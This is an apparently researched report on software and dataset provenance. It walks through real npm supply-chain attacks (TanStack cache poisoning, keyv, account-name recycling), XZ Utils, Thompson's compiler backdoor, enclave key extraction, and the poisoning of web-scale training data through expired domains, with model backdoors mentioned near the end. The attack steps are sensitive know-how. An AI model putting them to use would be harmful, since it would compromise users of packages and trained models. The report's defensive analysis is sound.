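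The benefit is also limited. In a census of attacks on npm packages since April 2023, only 17.5% of the 1,654 affected packages had any evidence before the attack, so pnpm had nothing to compare for the rest. That share is uncertain (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns dominate the data. In the 12 reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, mostly by building the package in their own repository, because pnpm checks only whether evidence exists and doesn't compare it with the expected source.

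A much cruder rule, refusing every release less than a day old, did better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41, because the malicious versions typically stayed online for about three hours. This works only as long as somebody else finds the malware first, so it can't be the only defence. Rules based on missing evidence also don't help when an attacker takes over the project's own workflow, because the malicious release then has all the right records.

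### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have to draw up an SBOM, in a common machine-readable format, that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies. The company would have to list `mailtidy`, but not necessarily the packages that `mailtidy` uses. It doesn't have to publish the list, though the authorities can ask for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 11 December 2027.

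The reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is then due a month after the notification. Ana has none of these duties if she maintains `mailtidy` as an unpaid hobby, but a company that sells a product containing it must take care in choosing the product's components. The Act does not require signed build provenance.

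The main rule in the United States applied to companies that sell software to the federal government, and grew out of President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. The attestation here was a form signed by a company official, with no digest and no link to any particular file.

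In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter version, under which vendors would have to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence for the government to check. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the original requirement too, in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. It may still use the form, and it may include a right to request an SBOM in its contracts, but no government-wide rule requires either.

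## Why did malicious packages carry valid attestations in 2026, and what would have stopped them?

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project for web developers. The packages carried valid provenance records that named TanStack's own repository and release workflow. The attacker hadn't stolen an npm password or forged a signature.

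### From an outside pull request to the registry

Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a timeline the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change from someone who can't edit the project directly.

GitHub can test such changes automatically. When a stranger sends one, GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval and gives the tests few permissions. A workflow that uses the trigger `pull_request_target` skips the approval and runs in the project's own security context. This is safe for jobs that never run the stranger's code, such as adding labels. TanStack also used the trigger in `bundle-size.yml`, a workflow that had to build the changed code to measure how the change affected the size of the packages.

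The attacker copied TanStack's repository, gave the copy an unrelated name so that searches for copies would miss it, and opened a pull request called "WIP: simplify history build". The rest went like this:

1. At 11:11, the attacker added a malicious script to the pull request, and `bundle-size.yml` ran it.
2. The script altered the folder in which the package manager pnpm keeps its downloads. When the job ended, GitHub saved the folder to the repository's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. TanStack had given the job read-only permissions, but those don't restrict writing to the cache.
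3. At 11:31, the attacker replaced the proposed change with TanStack's current code, so that the pull request appeared empty, and closed it. The altered cache stayed.
4. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started `release.yml`. This workflow looks up its cache under a name computed from the project's public list of dependencies, so the attacker had been able to compute the same name. The workflow restored the altered files and ran them.
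5. The malware searched the memory of the GitHub program that was running the job, found the identity token for trusted publishing, and uploaded packages to npm by itself.

A second merge a minute later led to a second batch. The malware had broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step both times. GitHub marked both runs as failed, although 84 new versions had appeared on npm. An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50.

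Linsley wrote the postmortem within hours and listed several open questions, including whether `bundle-size.yml` called the caching tool, which still needed to be confirmed in the logs. SLSA's later analysis gives the same chain of events.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's security advisory, reports that each malicious package contained an undeclared 2.3 MB file and listed an optional dependency at an address that began `github:tanstack/router`. GitHub serves commits from every copy of a repository under the original's address, so the attacker could make a commit look like TanStack's just by pushing it to their own copy. npm fetched that commit during installation and ran its script, which started the large file and then failed on purpose. npm discards optional dependencies that fail, so no trace of the dependency remained in the folder of installed packages. By then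 the malware had collected cloud keys and other credentials, and it tried to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. Investigators it hired found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its production code.

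### Checking one of the malicious releases

Suppose the company's spam filter also uses `@tanstack/history`, and its build system fetched version 1.161.9 that evening. The company runs the same four checks it used for `mailtidy`.

| Check | What the company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The record gives the digest of the file the attacker uploaded, which is the file the company has | Pass |
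| Signature and log | Fulcio issued the certificate for a genuine GitHub token, and the signature verifies | Pass |
| Source and builder | `TanStack/router`, `release.yml` on the main branch, a GitHub-hosted machine | Pass |
| Policy | An accepted builder, the official branch, provenance present | Pass |

A more diligent company might also read the commit that started the release. It would find an ordinary bug fix that a maintainer had merged.

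The record is accurate about the repository, the workflow and the machine. Most readers would also take it to mean that the workflow's own steps turned that commit into this file, but here malware running alongside those steps produced the file.

### The dispute over levels

Several press reports said the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, which would count against a level meant to withstand tampering during a build. According to SLSA, however, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires builds to be isolated from each other, including in the cache, so that one build cannot plant false entries that another will use. SLSA says a platform that met this requirement would have blocked the attack.

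SLSA is defending its own specification here, but its reading of the rules is correct. The claim is close to true by definition, since the attack depended on cache poisoning, which Level 3 forbids. Accepting only Level 3 packages would have been little help to the company that evening, because it would have blocked every legitimate package that has only npm's built-in provenance along with the malicious version.

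GitHub projects can reach Level 3 by building in a shared workflow that they call but don't write. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

According to SLSA, part of the problem lies outside all of its levels. No level checks whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad, so the `pull_request_target` mistake would have passed even at Level 3. Attackers can use that mistake to steal credentials without touching a build. The levels also don't show whether the code is what the maintainers meant to release. Once an attacker's code runs inside the trusted workflow, no check of the resulting record can reliably detect it.

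### Attackers who could push to the repository

The TanStack attacker needed an elaborate route because they had no rights in the repository. With a maintainer's account, none of that is necessary.

Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* reports that on 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the attacker pushed malicious code straight to the main branch and made a release, which GitHub's build service signed as usual. The provenance was accurate even by the stricter standard that the TanStack records did not meet, because the workflow's own steps built the package from that commit. A Level 3 platform would also have signed the release.

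Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that keyv had over 600 million downloads in the previous month. The malware used npm credentials from infected machines to publish altered versions of other packages, more than 400 in all. Uploading a package with a stolen npm token does not by itself give it provenance, so "valid provenance" describes the original keyv packages better than all 400.

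Two smaller cases show what an attacker can do with the workflow file. On 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 infected packages from Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` collection. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that the attackers had put a fake release workflow on short-lived branches, without touching the protected main branch. The packages had valid provenance, but the records named those branches, so a company that accepted only releases from the main branch would have refused them.

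In September, an attacker who could push to the main branch of the `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp` package changed three lines so that every push started a release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security firm CloudSEK, which found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm: "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key". Checking which branch the release came from wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could push to main.

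### XZ Utils and Axios

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, was compromised in 2024 without a stolen account. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years and gained the right to make releases. They then hid code in binary files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked this code during a build was in the release archive that Jia Tan prepared, but not in the public repository. On affected systems, the code let the holder of a secret key run commands through the standard remote login program.

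Jia Tan signed the archives with their own key, and the signatures were genuine. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have.

Provenance could have helped most in the attack on Axios, a library for requesting data over the web. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* dates the attack to March 2026 and attributes it to stolen credentials. The malicious versions reportedly lacked the provenance that Axios releases usually had. pnpm's optional check for releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones would have refused them.

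But attackers can avoid that mistake. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter on the JavaScript platform Node.js, describes a campaign that targeted the maintainers of Axios, Lodash, dotenv and other widely used packages. One target was asked to install "review software" from a direct download link. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer can often push to the repository as well, and the project's own workflow then generates the provenance. Commit, which sells scores for npm packages, calls trusted publishing the single most effective defence against credential theft, but TanStack was already using it when it was attacked.

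### Packages tied to abandoned names

Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reported in October. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them.

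Suppose Ana renames her GitHub account from `ana` to `ana-dev` and forgets to update the name on npm. An attacker registers the free name `ana`, creates the repository `ana/mailtidy` and adds a workflow file, `release.yml`. GitHub issues this workflow a genuine token. The names in the token match the ones npm has on record, so the attacker can publish `mailtidy`.

Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the attack on their own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. Bloom hasn't released the list, so outsiders can't check the count. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

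A release made this way has a valid provenance record that names the attacker's repository. Help Net Security suggests that users check whether the record names the right repository. For `mailtidy`, this check works if the company knows Ana's new name, but if the company still expects `ana/mailtidy`, the attacker's record matches. Comparing the permanent numbers, which Sigstore's certificates have a field for, would expose the swap in both cases.

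GitHub already knew that recycled names were a danger when Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add the permanent numbers to the part of the token that cloud services compare, automatically for repositories created after 18 June. GitHub announced the npm fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub did not make clear whether this also covers settings that projects had already used. According to Bloom, npm's arrangement with GitHub's competitor GitLab has the same weakness.

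### Which remedies fit which attack

The table applies six remedies to five of the cases. Each entry is an inference from how the attack worked, on the assumption that the remedy was in place and that somebody acted on its result.

| Remedy | TanStack | keyv | XZ Utils | Axios | Abandoned name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds (Build L3) | Stops it | No help | Little help | No help | No help |
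| Record of review by two people (Source L4) | No help | Stops it, if there is a second maintainer | Depends on the reviewer | Stops it | No help |
| Alert when a failed run publishes | Exposes it within minutes | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Independent rebuild from the real repository | Exposes it | No help | Exposes it, in principle | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Build in a secure enclave | Depends on what it measures | No help | Little help | No help | No help |
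| A maintainer's approval on npm before release | Stops it | Stops it, if the attacker has only the GitHub account | Not on npm | Uncertain | Stops it |

**Isolated builds** would have helped TanStack most. GitHub has since closed part of the gap. Its summary of its 2026 changes includes two from June: less trusted workflows can't alter a cache they share with other workflows, and the usual checkout tool by default won't fetch a stranger's code under the risky triggers. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack itself removed the trigger and switched off its caches. For XZ Utils, a rule that archives must come from a hosted build of the repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the unpacking script in public view, making the attack riskier but not preventing it.

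**Source records** address the keyv attack, where one hijacked account was enough to change the main branch. They don't address TanStack, because the malicious code never entered the main branch and the commit named in the record was harmless. They would have helped with XZ Utils only if the second reviewer had questioned a binary test file from a trusted colleague. Many small packages have only one maintainer, so they can't reach Source L4.

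A source rule also has to cover the branch the release comes from. In the Red Hat case, the protection on the main branch worked, but it didn't stop the malicious release, which came from a different branch.

**An alert on failed runs** takes little work to set up, and SLSA estimates that it would have detected the TanStack attack within minutes. The first batch reached npm at 19:20:39, and the run that published it failed eight seconds later. The second batch came at 19:26:14. An automatic block on further releases could have stopped the second batch, but a person reading an email probably wouldn't have reacted in time. The alert also depended on the attacker's carelessness. According to the postmortem, a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests, and then neither run would have failed. For the September attack, CloudSEK recommends an alert on changes to the lines that decide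 when a release workflow starts. The attacker changed those lines 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

**Approval on npm** came too late for TanStack. npm introduced it later in May as staged publishing. With it, a workflow can only queue a release, and a maintainer has to confirm the release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Dr. Web's *npm zwingt zur 2FA* explains that a project using trusted publishing can refuse all direct uploads from its workflows. The TanStack token would then have produced 84 unexpected entries in a queue. This remedy covers more of the 2026 cases than any other in the table because it separates the right to change the code from the right to release it. But it is optional and works only if maintainers look at what they approve. It may also fail against an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer, as may have been possible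 with Axios.

Users have some protection of their own. Since version 12, npm no longer runs scripts during installation or fetches dependencies from Git addresses by default. These defaults would have stopped the TanStack and keyv malware from starting at installation. They wouldn't have affected the September malware, which started only when somebody launched the program. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

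### Rebuilding somewhere else

A build is reproducible if anyone who has the same source, tools and instructions can produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often fail this test, for example because they write the current time into the package, include the name of a folder on the developer's machine, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Projects such as Debian, a Linux distribution, have spent years removing these differences.

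An independent rebuilder takes the public source, builds it on its own machines and publishes the result. In the TanStack case, the rebuilder wouldn't have shared the poisoned cache, so its package would have lacked the 2.3 MB file. A user could compare the two packages or, as SLSA suggests, install the rebuilder's copy.

The main objection is the high rate of mismatches that Solarin and colleagues found. But a large extra file that appears nowhere in the source deserves more suspicion than a changed timestamp. A rebuilder that sorts differences by kind could have flagged TanStack even without matching every package exactly.

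Comparing the XZ Utils release archive with its repository would have been harder, because release archives of such projects normally contain generated files that aren't in the repository, and Jia Tan's script was hidden among them. Many Linux distributions built their own packages from that archive, and even perfectly reproducible builds would have included the backdoor.

Several rebuilders give more assurance than one, provided they don't share a weakness. But they usually share a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor.

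### A backdoor with no source code

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a backdoor that remains after all its code has been removed from the source. His example was `login`, the program that checks passwords in Unix, the operating system he co-created.

The attacker first adds a rule to the compiler's source that inserts a secret password into `login` whenever the compiler builds it. The source of `login` shows nothing wrong, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the rule. So the attacker adds a second rule that makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source.

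Now both sources are clean. Anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source has to use the installed compiler, which puts the rules back in. Provenance for the new compiler would correctly record a harmless commit as its source. A hundred rebuilders who all started with the installed compiler would get identical files, each with the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. Call the suspect compiler `A` and its source `s`, and find a second compiler `T`, preferably from unrelated developers. The investigator first checks that `A` reproduces itself when it compiles `s`, then does two compilations and a comparison:

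- `X1 = T(s)`: compile the source with the second compiler.
- `X2 = X1(s)`: compile the same source again with the result.
- Check whether `X2` and `A` are identical, bit for bit.

`X1` will differ from `A` because `T` translates source code differently. But if `A` is a faithful translation of its source, both programs come from the same source, so they should behave alike and produce the same output from `s`. `A` produces a copy of itself from `s`, so `X2` should be identical to `A`.

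If `A` contains Thompson's rules, it produces a compiler that also contains them, while `X1` produces one that doesn't, so the comparison fails. `T` can have backdoors of its own, and the test misses the attack only if `T` also recognises `s` and inserts the same rules. That is much harder to arrange in a compiler that somebody else wrote. The investigator can choose `T` long after the attack and can repeat the test with other compilers.

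Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one in which someone had deliberately planted a trap of Thompson's kind. The method requires that the compiler always give the same output for the same input and that `T` can compile `s`, which can take a lot of work for a large compiler. Success shows that `A` matches its source. If someone has written a backdoor into the source itself, as the keyv attacker did with the library's code, double-compiling will reproduce it.

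### Builds in a secure enclave

Rebuilding checks a build afterwards, while a secure enclave is meant to make the first build trustworthy even if the machine's owner is not. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the operating system and the machine's administrator can't read it. It also computes a digest of the code it loads there, called a measurement, and signs a report containing that measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

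For `mailtidy`, the enclave would load a fixed set of build tools and build the package from Ana's commit. The signed report would contain the measurement of the tools and the digests of the commit and the package. The company would no longer have to trust the build platform's staff, but it would have to trust the manufacturer and whoever wrote the build tools.

This arrangement would have protected TanStack only if the enclave accepted nothing that the report didn't cover. If the build had restored the same shared cache, the malware would have run inside the enclave, and the encryption would have hidden it from the outside without stopping it. If the build had instead fetched every dependency by a digest listed in the commit, the poisoned files would have failed the comparison. The same rule would have protected an ordinary build machine, so the enclave would have added little in this case.

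Enclaves matter more when the platform itself is suspect, but the TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, undermines them in that case. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix used parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a server's memory and its main board and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but current server chips from Intel and AMD always encrypt a given value at a given address to the same result. By watching for repeated results while the chip made signatures, the researchers could work out the secret values involved and recover the keys that sign attestation reports.

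An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a build that never ran in an enclave. All the company's checks would succeed, as they did for `@tanstack/history`.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The TanStack and keyv attackers worked remotely and had neither, so an enclave's report is still as reliable against similar attackers as it was before. But a build platform's owner does have that access and control, and the enclave was meant to remove the need to trust the owner. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. A company can limit the risk by accepting reports only from specific chips it knows are in a guarded data centre, but then it is again trusting the data centre's operator.

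## How can datasets, labels and models carry a provenance record?

Many of the largest picture datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, unlike an npm package, which is a single file that everyone downloads from the same registry. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers of such lists avoid publishing the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever is there that day.

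### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use the delay between listing pictures and downloading them. Domain names are leased, and anyone can take one over after its owner stops paying. The attacker buys the expired domains in the list that hosted the most pictures per dollar and puts different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list. For $60 a year, the attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

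A successful attack needs far fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model put a chosen picture in the category they wanted. They also got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as obscene in more than 90% of attempts.

The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served only error messages, and logged who requested the missing images. They counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. New datasets are also exposed, because domains can expire while the images are being collected. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

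A published digest stops this attack. The maintainer computes the SHA-256 digest of each picture while collecting it and lists it next to the address. The downloader computes the digest again and discards any picture that doesn't match. The maintainer has to compute the original digest before an attacker takes over the domain, because a later one would match the attacker's picture.

Six of the ten datasets added digests after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But digests are useless if nobody checks them. Two older datasets of faces already had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no digests.

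Checking digests also rejects many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A downloader that required a match would discard the other 1.8 million, though websites had probably only resized or re-saved most of them. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small edits, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with a matching hash. A company with enough storage and the legal right to keep copies does better to save the pictures once and sign its own collection.

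### What to record about a label

A digest is enough to pin down a picture. A label is somebody's judgement under a particular set of instructions, so the company also needs to know who made it and how. For the spam labels, a useful record would look like this:

| Field | Example | What the company can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Digest of the email | Whether the annotator saw the same email |
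| Annotator | Worker 23, or a model's exact name and version | Everything that one person or model labelled |
| Instructions | Version 3, with the digest of the text | Every label made under a faulty rule |
| Time | 12 May, 10:42 | Labels made during an incident such as a break-in |
| Agreement | 3 of 3 annotators | Emails that people find hard to judge |
| Corrections | Changed from 0 to 1 on 2 June by reviewer 4 | What the label was when an earlier model trained on it |

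The labelling firm adds corrections as new entries and leaves the old ones in place.

Suppose the company orders another 20,000 labels, and the new filter lets fake parcel notices through. The company searches the file for messages about parcels and has someone outside the firm reread them. They find 240 fake notices, 62 of them mislabelled. With only the labels, the company wouldn't know why those notices were mislabelled or what else might be wrong, so it might have to reread all 20,000 emails.

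With the records, it can sort the errors. Sorting by annotator doesn't help, because all nine annotators made some. Agreement doesn't help either, because all three annotators agreed on 57 of the 62 wrong labels. Sorting by instructions does:

| Instructions | Labels in the file | Fake parcel notices | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 5,000 | 60 | 58 |
| All other versions | 15,000 | 180 | 4 |

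Version 3 was in use for two days in May. It contained a new sentence, "messages from delivery companies are ordinary mail", with no exception for fakes. The firm can recheck the 5,000 labels from those two days and leave the other 15,000 alone. If that sentence was the only change, the firm needs to recheck only the labels on messages about deliveries.

In *Tokengeist* (2026), language models marked which earlier parts of a conversation an answer drew on. GPT-5.4 went first, with a prompt that lacked some of the rules the other models received later. It had a defect rate of 18.9%, counting structural errors such as an answer drawing on a message that came after it. The paper attributes part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the other models to the prompt. Someone who knew only which model was used would have attributed the whole gap to the model.

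The version of the labelling instructions matters more when a model does the labelling. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that human annotators fill gaps in written rules through training, discussion and habit, while a model relies much more on the text. In its tests, some clarifications helped several models and others helped only particular ones, so a record needs to include both the model and the version of the instructions.

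Corrections matter because reference labels can be wrong too. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared models' labels for laboratory tests with those in ChEMBL, a database used in drug research. In over a third of the cases where most of the models disagreed with ChEMBL, they agreed with another database. The project's senior annotator also changed several of their own labels after seeing the evidence a model cited.

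### Who or what did the labelling

The annotator field can be wrong even if the firm fills it in honestly, because the worker listed there may be pasting the questions into a chatbot.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often participants in online studies use ChatGPT for their submissions. They studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers compared the workers' donated chat histories with the times of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

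In those studies, researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. They paid in all 60 payment decisions where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI. A customer's approval is therefore poor evidence that a person did the work. A worker number is more useful, because a firm that catches one heavy user can find everything else that person submitted. Without those 21 workers, the share of assisted submissions would fall to 0.4%.

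The 1% figure may be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. Most of the submissions were probably answers to research studies, so the rate may differ for commercial labelling jobs.

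In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This is compatible with a low rate of AI use. If 1% of answers are AI-assisted and the cases are independent, a researcher who collects 300 answers has a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Of the 44, about 27% kept such answers in the dataset with a flag, and 14% kept them without any special treatment, so later users of those unflagged datasets couldn't tell which answers were suspect.

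Careless human work is also expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of 41 paid workers, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Examples from local students cost $68.75 per 100, and the students were more accurate than the workers who called themselves experts in English.

Many projects now openly use a language model to label data. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) had a model label a large collection of prompts, then checked 100 of them by hand and found that the labels were correct more than 90% of the time in many categories. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 93% could easily be five points off in either direction. The mistakes included labels with no basis in the text, such as invented languages.

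Even an accurate model can mislead someone who uses its labels to test a hypothesis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks, and measured how often they led to wrong conclusions. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology or the framing of an issue. For 94% of the false hypotheses, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt made the hypothesis look true. A researcher could therefore make many false hypotheses look true by trying several combinations and reporting only the one that worked. A record of only the final model and prompt wouldn't expose this, so the record should also list the combinations that the researcher tried and dropped.

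### One signature over a whole folder

The firm has to deliver the records with the data in a form that nobody can change without being detected. Datasets and models are often folders of files. A model needs its weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the firm signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions.

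The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts, and it works like this:

1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the digests into one list, in the in-toto layout.
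3. It signs the list and saves the signature as a separate file, leaving the model as it was.
4. The recipient's tool checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the list.

Models can be hundreds of gigabytes, and the list lets a computer process several files at once. It also lets a user who needs only one of several versions in the folder check only that version's files, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group.

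The signer can use Sigstore's short-lived keys, a certificate from an established authority (often the company's own), a certificate that it issued to itself, or a plain key pair. With the last two, nobody else vouches for the signer's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the short-lived keys as the default, partly because Sigstore's public log could expose a dishonest employee who signs a model in the company's name.

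NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to CoSAI's paper, whose editors included an NVIDIA employee. The paper describes NGC as the first major model collection to do this but doesn't report how many users check the signatures.

Support for datasets is less advanced. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the tool in April and named dataset signatures as the next step. The June specification lists datasets among the files that one signature can cover. Because the tool only computes digests, the firm could sign a folder with `labels.csv` and its label records today. But in June the format lacked full support for extra fields, such as where training data came from, so a program can't identify from the signature which file in the folder holds the label records.

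### Descriptions that programs can read

Croissant fills part of that gap. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024 as a standard way to describe a dataset in a file that programs can read. The description gives the dataset's creators, licence and structure, and lists the addresses and digests of its files. An extension has fields for the labelling process, such as the number of annotations per item and the tools used. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two large hosting sites, automatically produce Croissant files for many of their datasets.

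A Croissant file isn't signed by default, and it is only as accurate as what the uploader entered. For a dataset like LAION-400M, a digest in the file could also be misleading. It would cover the list of image addresses but not the images themselves, so it would still match if an attacker bought expired domains and replaced the images there.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources in 2023 and showed that such descriptions can be very unreliable. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the datasets had no licence information, and the error rate was over 50%. In 2024 the group studied 14,000 websites and found that many had begun to forbid AI companies from collecting their text. Within a year, such restrictions covered more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection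 of web text. A record also needs the date of collection, because a site's terms may have changed afterwards.

The next step is to connect each model with the data it was trained on, which both common SBOM formats can now do. CycloneDX added models and datasets in 2023, and in 2024 SPDX added a way to record that a model was "trained on" a given dataset. If the company keeps such a bill of materials for every version of its spam filter, it can look up the digest of the faulty label file and see which versions to retrain. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes this kind of search across many organisations as a goal, but it works only if every organisation along the way keeps the record. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the major developers of language models keep their training data secret, so a company that builds on one of those models can record the model's name but not its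 training data.

Governments have begun to recommend these measures. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on AI data security with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to record where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, to check digests, and to sign each revision of the data. It also describes the expired-domain attack.

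### Proving what a model was trained on

A bill of materials contains the developer's claims about the training data, and the developer may be lying. An auditor could check by repeating the whole training run, but that takes as much computation as the original, and small differences in hardware mean that two runs never end with exactly the same weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) instead propose that the developer give the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor then makes three kinds of check.

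The first concerns the random numbers that set the model's initial weights and the order of the data. The developer must compute them from a seed `s`, which depends on a digest of every training example:

`s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )`

Here `H` is a hash function, `d₁` to `dₙ` are the examples, and `r` is a small number that the developer may choose. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, so a developer can't easily find a second, innocent-looking dataset that would have led to the same model. This should also rule out rigged starting numbers like those Goldwasser and colleagues used for their backdoor.

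The second check relies on a habit of language models. Right after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. For an example `d` and a checkpoint `W`, the auditor computes

`M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d`

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer trained on the stated data in the stated order, `M` should be highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model saw `d`. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. Testing 1% of the data is enough, and together the first two checks cost about 1.3% as much as the original training.

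For the third check, the auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints that look suspicious and compares the result with what the developer reported. This takes extra computation, and the auditor needs suitable hardware.

Choi and colleagues tried their checks on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The checks detected a history pasted together from two training runs, invented checkpoints, and the omission of part of the data. Secretly added data was harder to detect, because the auditor can't test for undisclosed texts. Repeating a segment of training would reveal the addition, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. A modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect planted backdoors. It would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. The method also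 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

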